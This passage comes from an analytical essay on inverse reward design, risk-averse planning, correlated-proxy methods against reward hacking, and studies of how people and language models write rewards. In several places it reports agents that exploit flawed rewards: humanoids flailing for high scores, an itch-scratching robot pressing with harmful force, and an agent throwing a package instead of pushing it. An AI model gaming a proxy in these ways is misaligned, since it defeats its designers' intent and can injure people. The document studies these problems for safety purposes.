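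Filan's point holds, so the case for avoidance has to come from facts about the robot's surroundings, which differ between applications. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, contrast a self-driving car that detects a strange object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, because a wrong guess could kill someone. A wrong guess by the vacuuming robot would do little harm, and the robot is useless if it avoids every new carpet.

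*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* formalises the premise for very capable agents. In its model, nearly all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing to the designer, while the current world is worth much more. An agent that knows nothing about the designer's wishes or its environment does little damage. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward is far more dangerous, because it can bring about the outcome with the highest reward, which is almost certainly one of the worthless ones.

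The model assumes this distribution of outcomes, so it isn't evidence that real outcomes are distributed this way. Under its conditions, the danger comes from strong optimisation, and random or simple behaviour is safe. The model therefore supports distrusting a plan that looks excellent only because of a poorly understood feature. It gives much less support to a blanket rule against touching anything new, and its theorems don't really describe a robot that would save four steps by crossing an unknown surface.

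### Softer kinds of caution

The worst case in a sample is a crude measure of risk because it doesn't account for how probable the bad candidate is. It also depends on which candidates happen to be drawn. If one candidate in a hundred gives lava a very low reward, a sample of ten has a 10% chance of including such a candidate, and a sample of a hundred has a 63% chance. A larger sample therefore tends to make the robot more cautious, even if nobody chose the sample size for that purpose.

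Brown and colleagues criticise worst-case planning as overly conservative, and cite inverse reward design's avoidance of lava as an example. Their alternative is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance that averages over the worst few per cent of cases. For a continuous distribution of scores $X$,

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X] = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_{\alpha}[X]\right]$$

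where $\text{VaR}_{\alpha}$, the value at risk, is the score that a plan reaches or exceeds with probability $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR is the average over the worst 5%. Their robot maximises a mixture of this and the ordinary average:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X]$$

The method ignores risk at $\lambda = 1$ and considers only the bad tail at $\lambda = 0$. It accepts any distribution over rewards, and the paper lists the posterior from inverse reward design as one source.

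Suppose Rob has a hundred equally likely candidates. In 99 of them an unfamiliar surface makes no difference, and in the last one it costs 50 a cell (lava) or 2 a cell (a delicate floor). The shortcut has six steps and four unfamiliar cells, and the known path scores −10:

| Shortcut over | Average | Worst 5% | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, −50 in one candidate | −8 | −46 | −206 |
| Delicate floor, −2 in one candidate | −6.08 | −7.6 | −14 |

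A robot that plans for the average over the candidate rewards takes both shortcuts, across the floor and through the lava, and one that plans for the worst candidate takes neither. Only a robot that plans with CVaR crosses the floor but goes around the lava.

Brown and colleagues tested their method on the problem of when a factory should replace ageing machine parts. Doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The risk-neutral plan never replaced anything. Plans that gave some weight to the worst outcomes sometimes replaced parts, which reduced the worst losses considerably and lowered expected reward only a little.

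Their second experiment shows that the reference point matters for CVaR too. A robot watched a demonstrator cross white cells and avoid red ones, then had to plan a route from a corner the demonstrator never visited. When it scored its plans in absolute terms, with $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, it took a shortcut through a red cell. Some of the bad candidate rewards penalized white cells heavily and red ones only slightly more, so a short route was the best protection. When it scored its plans relative to the demonstrator, the risky candidates were those that penalized red cells severely, so it avoided red cells.

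*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that a robot scored relative to a demonstrator imitates her where the reward is uncertain, but can do better than she did where the robot is confident that some states are good or bad.

Another option is to subtract the variance of the reward from its average. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared this with the per-step worst case on 12 × 12 grids, in a system that also asked its designer questions. He tried samples of 10 and 100 for the worst case, and multiplied the variance by 1 or by 100. Multiplying the variance by 1 gave the best combination of reward and certainty. But while the robot was still unsure of the true reward, all this caution tended to keep it close to its starting cell, and it earned far less reward than it could have. Liampas calls this failure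 "blindness to success".

A variance penalty also treats good surprises like bad ones. If a terrain is equally likely to be worth 0 or +50 a cell, its mean is 25 and its variance is 625, so it scores −600, and the robot would rather cross a terrain it knows to be worth −50 a cell. Liampas warns that, in the extreme case, a robot could prefer a harmful action because it is certain of the result. CVaR avoids this particular problem, because a plan that can only turn out better than another never scores worse.

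### Trusting the reward where behaviour is familiar

All these planners start from a posterior, so someone had to specify the training environment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from the designer's expectations about behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue that someone who writes a reward by hand usually imagines how the system will behave and picks a reward that captures her aims under that behaviour. For example, in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes as long as everyone drives roughly normally.

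Laidlaw and colleagues describe normal behaviour with a base policy, a rule for choosing actions that the designer already has. A proxy qualifies if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits, however much the two differ elsewhere. The base policy is also their reference point for reward hacking, which occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

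The correlation assumption changes which parts of the proxy Rob should trust. Inverse reward design assumes that Alice could have seen and corrected any route on the training map, including one through a pond she never looked at. Under the correlation assumption, Rob should be as uncertain about a pond that the base policy never enters as he is about lava in Hawaii. Inverse reward design also assumes that a careful designer has checked what happens when the robot optimises her proxy in the training environment, whereas a correlated proxy can fail even there as soon as anyone optimises it.

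As a remedy, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward for straying from the base policy. With $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, the robot maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_{\pi}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and $\mu_\pi$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends on each state and action. The divergence $\chi^2$ is the sum of $\mu_\pi^2/\mu_{\text{base}}$ over all states and actions, minus one. If the base policy spends 1% of its time on lava and Rob's shortcut spends two thirds, $\chi^2$ is about 44. With $\rho = 0.8$, the penalty is about four standard deviations of the proxy. A policy that spends 2% of its time on lava gets a penalty of only 0.06 standard deviations. If the base policy never touches lava, the penalty for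 the shortcut is infinite.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that this objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They tested it on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and the training of language models on human feedback. In all four, penalising differences in the states a policy reaches led to higher true reward than the usual method of penalising differences in its actions.

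Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, bring back the worst case. Their robot considers every reward function with the given correlation to the proxy and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. They show that the true reward improves on the base policy's by at least

$$\rho\,\bar{R} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar{R}^2}$$

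where $\bar{R}$ is how far the new policy raises the proxy above the base policy's average, in standard deviations. Take a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation, with $\rho = 0.8$. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true reward is certain to improve by at least 0.2 of its own standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the bound is −0.4, so the policy might be worse than the one it replaced.

Liu and colleagues' method is built to maximise worst-case reward, and in five test environments it did better on that measure than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. It also had higher average rewards across a wide range of correlations. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of the method lets the designer see which weights make the worst-case reward so low.

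Both methods still require a guess about what the designer had in mind. Someone must pick the base policy, and must choose $\rho$ without seeing the true reward. The methods also don't answer the pot-of-gold objection. The correlation places no limit on the reward where the base policy never goes, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy visits. A robot that stays within them will avoid both lava and gold if its base policy has never touched either.

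## How rewards are written in practice

The lava example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues depends on a designer who chooses reward weights by watching how the robot behaves under them, and who never considers environments other than those where she watched it. There is good evidence that real designers choose weights this way, but much less evidence that they fail to consider other environments.

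### Self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The reviewers studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the papers' authors. Eight teams described how they had arrived at their reward. All eight had written down a weighted sum of features, trained a car on it, and changed the weights or the features until the car drove well enough.

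Knox and colleagues warn that tuning a reward by trial and error may fit it to the context in which its designers test it, with unknown effects elsewhere. This concern is close to the premise of inverse reward design. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving rewards, and suggest that the designers would have caught any through trial and error.

The rewards did worse on a choice that their designers may never have seen a car face. Knox and colleagues compared an imaginary car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could score both for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. All nine would score setting out above staying parked even for a car that drove only as safely as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine was for a racing video game.

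Careful tuning could leave such a flaw in place. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash. A safe ten-kilometre trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores 2 and staying parked scores 0. On the training roads the car can avoid crashing, so it drives safely and its designer sees nothing wrong. On an icy day when half of all trips end in a crash halfway, setting out scores 6 on average, so the car sets out. If a crash should lose it 1,000 points, the average is about −490 and the car should stay parked. Any crash weight below +5 produces the same safe driving on the training roads, so a robot using inverse reward design would finish training unsure how bad a crash is. If it planned cautiously with the parked car as its reference point, it would stay parked on the ice.

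But some designers may have kept the penalty low on purpose. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a heavy penalty can teach a half-trained car never to move, because it still drives badly. Rewards in 13 of the 19 papers contain other hints to the learner, known as reward shaping, such as a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Inverse reward design can handle such weights because it uses only the driving they produce.

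To work out what driving a reward leads to in training, the robot needs the details of how the designers set up the task. Only one of the ten papers Knox and colleagues reviewed fully described the reward, the conditions that end a trip, the length of a time step and the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the papers' authors.

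### Thirty experts in a grid world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four American research universities, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose the reward, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings.

Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

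Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two of the 30 kept their first. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues told the participants to write a reward that would work for all twelve placements of the food and water. They computed the best plan under each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent as well fed as possible. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. In all, 16 rewards (53%) failed to express the task, 11 of them only in the harder, opposite-corner placements.

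One participant assigned a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of the two problems, and 1 for having neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step. Eating earns it another 0.5 per step until thirst returns, which takes about ten steps, so a stay at the food adds about 5. Walking back thirsty, the agent earns 0.55 less per step than it would at the water. In this participant's grid, the food was three steps away at best and nine at worst, so the agent loses about 1.7 or about 5 on the walk back. On the longer route, it also has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food, so it does best to stay at the water and go hungry.

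The five rewards that failed everywhere look careless, but the other eleven are harder to classify. The simulator drew a new placement each time a participant trained an agent, and a third of the placements put food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained four agents had about a 20% chance of never seeing such a placement, so roughly six of the 30 participants would have missed it. Some of the participants who wrote the eleven rewards had therefore probably seen food and water in opposite corners and still submitted a reward that fails there. They may not have noticed the failure because they were watching agents that were still learning and may not yet have found the bad plan that the reward favours.

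### Tuned to one algorithm

Participants also fitted their rewards to particular learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy placements. Of these, 15 (68%) had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one participant's dropped reward, a standard algorithm kept the agent from being hungry for about 138,000 of a million training steps, compared with about 1,000 with the reward that participant submitted.

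Because the test replaced the participants' own algorithms with standard ones, it shows how much a reward's success can depend on the learner, not that the participants chose badly for the algorithm they had. In a larger experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07.

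Inverse reward design assumes that the designer can predict what the robot will do with each proxy reward, but in practice she sees only what one algorithm has learned by the time she stops training. A record of the training environment should therefore include the algorithm, its settings and the length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train longer on the final reward than on the candidates they compared. If so, the finished robot may do things nobody saw during tuning.

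Most participants (83%) made the mistake of setting each state's reward by how good the state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant ranked being hungry and thirsty as worst and being neither as best, but the best plan under the resulting reward is to drink forever.

A model that treats designers' errors as independent does not fit an error that so many of them share. The error also weakens the case for ignoring the written numbers, because this participant's numbers correctly mark the best and worst states, while the behaviour they produce suggests that the participant likes to see the agent drink. Booth and colleagues propose building such systematic errors into the inference, possibly starting from inverse reward design.

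### Choosing and tuning with a measure

Picking the better of two finished rewards is easier than writing one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 practitioners to do this, again in Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw clips of 12 runs, ranked from best to worst by a supposed domain expert, though the ranking actually came from the task's own score. Over four rounds, they chose which of two rewards better matched the expert's preferences.

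In some conditions, participants also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of runs matches the expert's. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs that the reward and the expert order the same way minus the share they order differently. Four runs make six pairs, so a reward that orders one pair differently from the expert scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

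When participants had only the rewards and the ranked clips, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Adding the coefficient raised the success rate to 93%, and adding a plot of the rankings as well raised it to 95%.

In the designer model, someone choosing between two proxies picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\beta$ is the carefulness parameter and $\Delta$ is the difference in the true reward the proxies earn. A success rate of 65% corresponds to $\beta\Delta = 0.62$, and 93% to $\beta\Delta = 2.59$, so the coefficient had about the same effect as quadrupling $\beta$. This estimate is rough because it treats all pairs of rewards as equally far apart and all participants as equally careful, although three participants chose perfectly without help.

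A follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had another 11 practitioners tune the weights themselves. The reward function had eight weights and was for Lunar Lander, in which an agent lands a simulated spacecraft. Participants saw 15 pairs of clips, each marked with the expert's preference, and after every change they saw how their reward function scored the clips. Six also saw its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Nobody trained an agent while tuning.

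Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The second figure has a standard error of 20 points. With five people in that group, this means one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. These five had not rushed, since they changed their weights about 50 times on average, compared with about 44 in the other group. Time spent tuning is therefore a poor guide to $\beta$.

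The follow-up also has limited coverage, since a reward can match the expert on all 15 pairs and still favour a manoeuvre that appears in none of them. The earlier study warns that clips from only one region of possible behaviour may not reveal a reward's faults elsewhere, and recommends clips that show very different behaviour.

### Language models as designers

Programs increasingly design rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) calls the process iterative reward design and abbreviates it to IRD, which is also a common abbreviation for inverse reward design. Iterative reward design produces a reward, while inverse reward design interprets one.

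The paper introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that runs published methods in a common loop. A language model receives a description of the task and either the simulator's source code or a simplified outline of it, but not the reward that comes with the simulator, called the reference reward. The model writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent on each, evaluates the agents, usually keeps the best reward, and gives the model feedback for the next round. Most methods in the main comparison ran five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 trained agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward.

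A robot that must infer what its designer wanted has one clear advantage when the designer is a language model rather than Alice, because the prompt, the simulator and every training run are recorded. The record may still not include everything the model drew on, since the benchmarks are public and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* acknowledges that the models may have seen them in their training data.

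The loop also selects rewards by the behaviour they produce in training, as Assumption 1 says a designer does. Later rounds mostly adjust coefficients. Over five rounds, the winning rewards generally moved no closer to the reference reward, even where the agents' scores improved. This supports interpreting a reward by the behaviour it produces rather than by its weights, since quite different weights can work equally well.

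But the loop selects by a score, and the score may not measure what people want. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid should walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the reference reward. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. Hand-written controllers that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot earned about as much, so the reference reward itself is flawed. On another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

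In a small human study, two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips, knowing the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. Their ratings agreed well on whether an agent had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). The verdict on the humanoids is firmer than these figures suggest, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on those tasks were the lowest possible. It does not carry over to every task, since only 11 of the 75 clips with high marks for completion across all tasks got very low marks for naturalness.

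Some systems replace the score with a model that watches the agent. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared their own system of this kind with Eureka, an earlier one that uses only numerical feedback. When told to have a humanoid push a package to a target, Eureka produced a reward that led the humanoid to throw it there instead. On four humanoid tasks, agents trained by the new system scored 0.70 for following the instructions, against 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for rewards written by people. However, another language model gave these ratings, and BIRD's results are a reason to treat them with care. In BIRD, the model that judged the clips strayed furthest from the benchmark score on the best agents, while human raters matched the score about as well on those agents as on the others.

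### Would a model remember the lava?

A language model has read about hazards such as lava and ice, so it might write a penalty for one that never occurs in its simulator. Alice did not do this. None of these studies tested whether language models do this, so what follows is inferred from how the loop works.

The model can only penalise what its program can measure, so if the simulator has no variable for lava, the reward cannot include it. Suppose the source code does define a lava cell, but the training map contains none. The model writes eight candidates, six with −50 for lava and two with zero. The lava weight has no effect on any training run, so the selection step picks a winner by how the agent handles grass and distance. The winner has a 75% chance of including the penalty, the same as the share of candidates that included it, and even forty training runs would add no information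 about lava.

Selection can also remove sensible reward terms, because terms that lower the training score tend to disappear. If the model adds a general penalty for moving fast over unfamiliar ground, and that penalty slows the agent in training, the candidate reward scores worse and will probably be rejected. Terms that don't lower the score survive by luck. People who run such a system can counter this through the prompt. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a successor to Eureka whose prompt includes a request for stable, smooth motion, because its policies will run on real robots.

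A robot using inverse reward design would ignore a −50 penalty that survived, just as it would ignore one from Alice. Ignoring the penalty probably wastes more information when a model wrote it, because a model is more likely than Alice to have drawn on general knowledge. The value of −50 would still be a guess that had not been tested in any run.

### What nobody has recorded

None of these studies set out to record which situations the designers had in mind. They measured how people tuned their rewards and how well the results worked, so they are mainly evidence of how much care designers took. Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and sorted their comments by theme, but the reported themes concern strategies and mistakes. The user studies in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* gave people the environments to design for. None of the studies tested a finished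 reward on something its designer had never encountered, as happens to Alice's reward in Hawaii.

An experiment could ask each designer, before her first run and after her last, to list what she expects the robot to encounter. The experimenters would log the runs she watched, then test her reward on terrain missing from the training map, some of which she had listed and some of which she had not. If the reward worked on the listed terrain but failed on the rest, her list would describe the training environment better than the map does.

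Some designers may soon write down part of what they had in mind when they designed a reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes that a designer list her objectives before choosing any weights, and keep asking why each one matters until she reaches the fundamental ones. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". She then fits the weights by judging made-up pairs of outcomes, which need not come from any training environment. But if she lists "minimise collisions", we learn that she cares about collisions, not whether she ever considered icy roads.

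## When the designer had more or fewer situations in mind

Inverse reward design depends on which situations the designer considered, and nobody has yet recorded which ones real designers consider. The robot's makers have to guess, and the obvious guess is that the designer considered exactly the terrain on the map she tested on. But she may have thought about terrain that the map lacked, or never looked at some that it contained.

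### Terrain she considered but never tested

If Alice left the lava weight at zero because Rob has heatproof wheels, disregarding that weight adds four steps to each of Rob's trips. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell argues that the lava weight made no difference in development, so the designer probably didn't think very hard about it. Rob can check whether the weight made a difference by planning on the training map with different lava weights. But the claim that Alice didn't think hard about it is a guess, and it could easily be wrong. Engineers may worry about conditions they can't simulate, and writing down a weight may be all they can do about them.

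A robot that disregards such weights also loses the designer's ranking of hazards. Suppose Alice's test park has neither lava nor hot ash, but she still assigns −50 to lava and −5 to ash. After deployment, Rob must choose between two routes of equal length, one with a single lava cell and one with three ash cells. Alice's weights give the lava route −50 and the ash route −15, so she would want Rob to take the ash route. Rob has learned nothing about either terrain and thinks each is equally likely to be worth 0 or −50 per cell. It therefore expects −25 on average and −50 at worst from the lava route, and −75 on average and −150 at worst from the ash route. Rob drives over the lava whether it plans for the average or the worst case. Underestimating what Alice considered usually just wastes time, but it can be dangerous when every available route contains something new.

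### Terrain on the map that she never inspected

Now suppose the training map does contain lava, in four cells of a six-step shortcut beside the ten-step dirt path. Alice leaves the lava weight at zero. Rob would take the shortcut under her proxy, but she only watched it cross a different part of the park. Rob doesn't know this, so it assumes she saw the shortcut and accepted it.

The exponential in the designer model makes Rob extremely confident. Let the lava weight, true or written, be either 0 or −50, with equal prior probabilities, and let the carefulness parameter $\beta$ be 0.5. If the true weight is −50, the shortcut is worth −206 to Alice and the dirt path −10. The probability that she writes 0 is then

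$$\frac{e^{-103}}{e^{-103}+e^{-5}} \approx 3\times 10^{-43}$$

compared with 0.88 if lava is harmless. Rob's probability that lava is dangerous drops from 50% to about $3\times 10^{-43}$. Cautious planning can't rescue it, because Rob will never draw the −50 candidate in a sample. Only a planner that worked through an explicit list of candidates, however improbable, would still go around.

A milder hazard would leave Rob more worried. If the alternative to 0 were −2 a cell, the shortcut would be worth −14 to Alice, and Rob would still assign a 12% probability to the cells being harmful. The model assumes that a designer is less likely to make a mistake the more reward it would lose her, which is sensible for mistakes she can see. But the harm done by a route she never watched doesn't affect what she writes, so here the assumption makes Rob least careful about the worst hazards.

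Lowering $\beta$ is a poor remedy. At $\beta = 0.05$, Rob still puts the chance that lava is dangerous at only 1 in 10,000. It also loses most of what it knew about grass, with its confidence that Alice minds about grass falling from 88% to 55% on the earlier map with the lawn.

Lava in other parts of the map misleads Rob much less. If it lies on a thirty-step loop that Rob would never take under Alice's proxy, Rob can conclude that a lava cell isn't worth +50, since a designer who wanted Rob to visit lava would have written a reward that sent it there. But Rob learns next to nothing about whether lava is harmless or harmful. The dangerous mistake can happen only with a route that the proxy favours and the designer didn't watch, so the robot's makers can concentrate on the terrain along those routes and find out whether anyone saw Rob cross it.

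Even if Alice watched a run, she may not have considered all its consequences. In Filan's variant of the story, the robot Rob crosses lava unharmed, and people who touch it afterwards burn their hands. Alice could watch the crossing and approve of it without thinking about who would touch the robot next.

### One odd cell

In an invented example, Rob can save four steps, each with a reward of −1, by crossing one odd-looking cell. The cell's true weight is −10 with a prior probability of 0.2 and 0 otherwise, and Alice gave it a weight of 0 in the reward she wrote.

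Let $c$ be the probability that she considered the cell. If she did, she writes the right weight 95% of the time and the other value 5% of the time. If she didn't, the weight stays at its default of 0. She therefore writes 0 with probability $1 - 0.95c$ when the true weight is −10, and with probability $1 - 0.05c$ when it is 0. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(-10 \mid \text{wrote } 0) = \frac{0.2\,(1-0.95c)}{0.2\,(1-0.95c) + 0.8\,(1-0.05c)} = \frac{0.2\,(1-0.95c)}{1-0.23c}$$

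Going around counts as zero in the table, so a positive number means that Rob should cross:

| $c$ | Probability of −10 | Crossing, on average | Crossing, worst 5% | Crossing, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | +2.0 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | +2.8 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.9 | 3.7% | +3.6 | −3.3 | −6 |
| 1 | 1.3% | +3.9 | +1.4 | −6 |

A robot that plans for the average always crosses, because even a 20% chance of losing 10 is a smaller expected loss than four steps. A robot that plans strictly for the worst case always goes around, because losing 10 always remains possible. Each robot would make the same choice without any information about what Alice had considered.

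Only the planner that averages over the worst 5% of cases responds to $c$. When −10 has a probability $p$ below 5%, it makes up a share $p/0.05$ of those cases, so crossing scores $4 - 200p$. The robot crosses if $p$ is below 2%, which requires $c$ to be above about 0.97, and few robot makers could be that sure of what a designer had in mind.

If the worst-case planner uses a sample of candidates, its choice again depends on the sample size. At $c = 1$, a sample of 50 contains the −10 candidate about 48% of the time, so a robot with the same beliefs would cross in roughly half of its runs and go around in the others. It would go around 12% of the time with a sample of 10 and 93% with a sample of 200.

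Suppose Rob assumes $c = 1$ when Alice never thought about the cell. The worst-5% planner then crosses, using a 1 in 77 chance of the penalty when the real chance is 1 in 5. If the penalty is real, each crossing leaves Rob 6 worse off than the detour. These losses don't average out over repeated crossings, because the cell has the same weight every time. Over a hundred crossings, Rob either gains 400 or loses 600 relative to the detour, and it can't tell which because it never sees the true reward.

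The opposite mistake is to assume $c = 0$ when she did consider the cell. The worst-5% planner then goes around and gives up 3.9 per trip on average. With these numbers, this mistake is worse on average, because crossing an unconsidered cell still gains 2. But someone who chose a worst-5% planner wanted to avoid a one-in-five chance of a loss, and assuming she considered the cell when she didn't removes that protection without warning.

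With a more serious hazard, a wrong assumption about coverage can also lower the average reward. If the bad value changes from −10 to −50 and everything else stays the same, crossing loses 6 on average at $c = 0$, so the average-reward planner goes around. At $c = 1$ it expects to gain 3.4 by crossing, so it crosses, and loses an average of 6 per trip if its assumption about coverage is wrong. It switches to crossing at a $c$ of about 0.7. The worst-5% planner goes around at every value of $c$, because even a 1.3% chance of losing 50 outweighs the four steps saved by crossing when only the worst 5% of outcomes count.

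In that last case, caution protects Rob from the wrong $c$ only because Alice slips 5% of the time, however bad the cell is. In the inverse reward design model, the chance of a slip shrinks exponentially with how bad it would be, which is why the probability of lava on the shortcut fell to $10^{-43}$. A small fixed chance that the designer never looked would keep that probability from falling so far.

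### A written penalty shows that she thought about it

Suppose Alice had written −10 for the odd cell instead of 0. A designer who never considers the cell leaves the default in place, so she must have considered it. The probability that the true weight is −10 is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 83\%$$

whatever the value of $c$, as long as it isn't zero. Rob needs to estimate $c$ only to interpret a default. At 83% even the average-reward planner goes around, since crossing now loses 4.3.

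Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method would discard this −10 if the training environment didn't contain the cell, and Rob would keep its prior of 20%. An average-reward planner would then cross a cell that Alice had explicitly marked as bad.

Treating default weights differently from deliberate ones also avoids the problem with the Gaussian reading, under which an accidental zero is as reliable as a deliberate −50.

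A non-default weight is limited evidence of what the designer had in mind. Rob has to know the default to recognize one, and a designer who copies a reward from an older project may carry over a weight of −50 that someone else chose for another robot. A language model that writes rewards may add a penalty routinely. If the designer never tested the weight, Rob should trust its sign, and perhaps its place in her ranking of hazards, more than its exact size.

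How Alice should write the reward also depends on how Rob will interpret it. Filan raised this in the interview by asking how far the analysis should go towards an equilibrium between designer and robot. Hadfield-Menell thought his remedy, adding missing terrain to the development environment, was a better way to represent such strategic improvements. Alice may be able to add lava, but she may have no usable simulation of icy roads or a crowd of frightened people. In those cases, she can still pass on what she knows through the weights she chooses deliberately, if the robot takes them into account.

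### Editing one weight

The robot's makers can test whether the inference uses a particular weight by changing only that weight in the proxy, rerunning the inference and checking whether the posterior changes.

Changing Alice's lava weight from 0 to −50 doesn't change the posterior on the lava-free map. On the map with the lava shortcut, the same change makes Rob take the dirt path instead and raises the probability that lava is dangerous from almost zero to 89%, so Rob had been interpreting her 0 there as a judgement about lava.

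The check takes much less computation than a full inference. The posterior can't change unless the training feature counts change, so the makers can plan once with each edited proxy and compare the counts. For a reward with fifty features and three trial values for each, this takes 150 planning problems.

The makers should try large values of both signs, because one small edit can miss a weight's effect. On the lava shortcut, Rob changes its route only when the lava weight falls below −1, because the penalty for four lava cells then exceeds the penalty for the four steps they save. If the makers only changed the weight from 0 to −0.5, they might wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. For lava on the thirty-step loop, even −50 has no effect, but +50 does.

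They then compare the result with what they know about the designer:

| | The posterior stays put | The posterior moves |
|---|---|---|
| She considered the terrain | Rob is discarding her judgement | Rob is using her judgement |
| She never considered it | Rob relies on its prior, as it should | Rob mistakes an oversight for approval |

They can fix the bottom right case by fencing off the lava shortcut in the training environment and repeating the inference. No available route then contains lava, so the inferred weight on lava returns to the prior. In the top left case, they can add to the training environment a lava patch that she says she had in mind. Rob will then infer from the zero weight she gave lava that crossing it is acceptable. This amounts to pretending that she watched Rob cross, so they need good evidence that she thought the crossing through.

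The edits show how Rob interprets the reward, not what Alice considered. If an edit doesn't change the posterior, that isn't a sign that she forgot something. For example, changing the weight on the target has no effect if every training route ends there, though she certainly had the target in mind. To compare Rob's interpretation with what she considered, the makers need to check a record of the runs she inspected or ask her about the cell.

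### What people infer from things left unsaid

Listeners face the same problem when they interpret a speaker. The inference from "some of the apples are red" to "not all of them are" makes sense only if the speaker has seen all the apples. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) tested whether people take the speaker's knowledge into account.

In their first experiment, 50 people recruited online read short stories about a speaker with three objects. In one story, letters to Laura's company almost always contain cheques, and three letters arrive. Laura says that she has looked at one, two or all three letters, and that some have cheques inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of cheques, from zero to three. Cheques had to be common in the story because otherwise a low bet on three could reflect a belief that cheques are rare.

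Participants bet much less on three cheques than on two when Laura had looked at all three letters, but not when she had looked at only one or two. The comparisons in the latter two conditions included only 32 and 29 people, so they alone might have missed a weak inference. But participants in both of these conditions also bet clearly more on three cheques than participants did when Laura had seen all three letters, which is direct evidence that her knowledge affected their bets.

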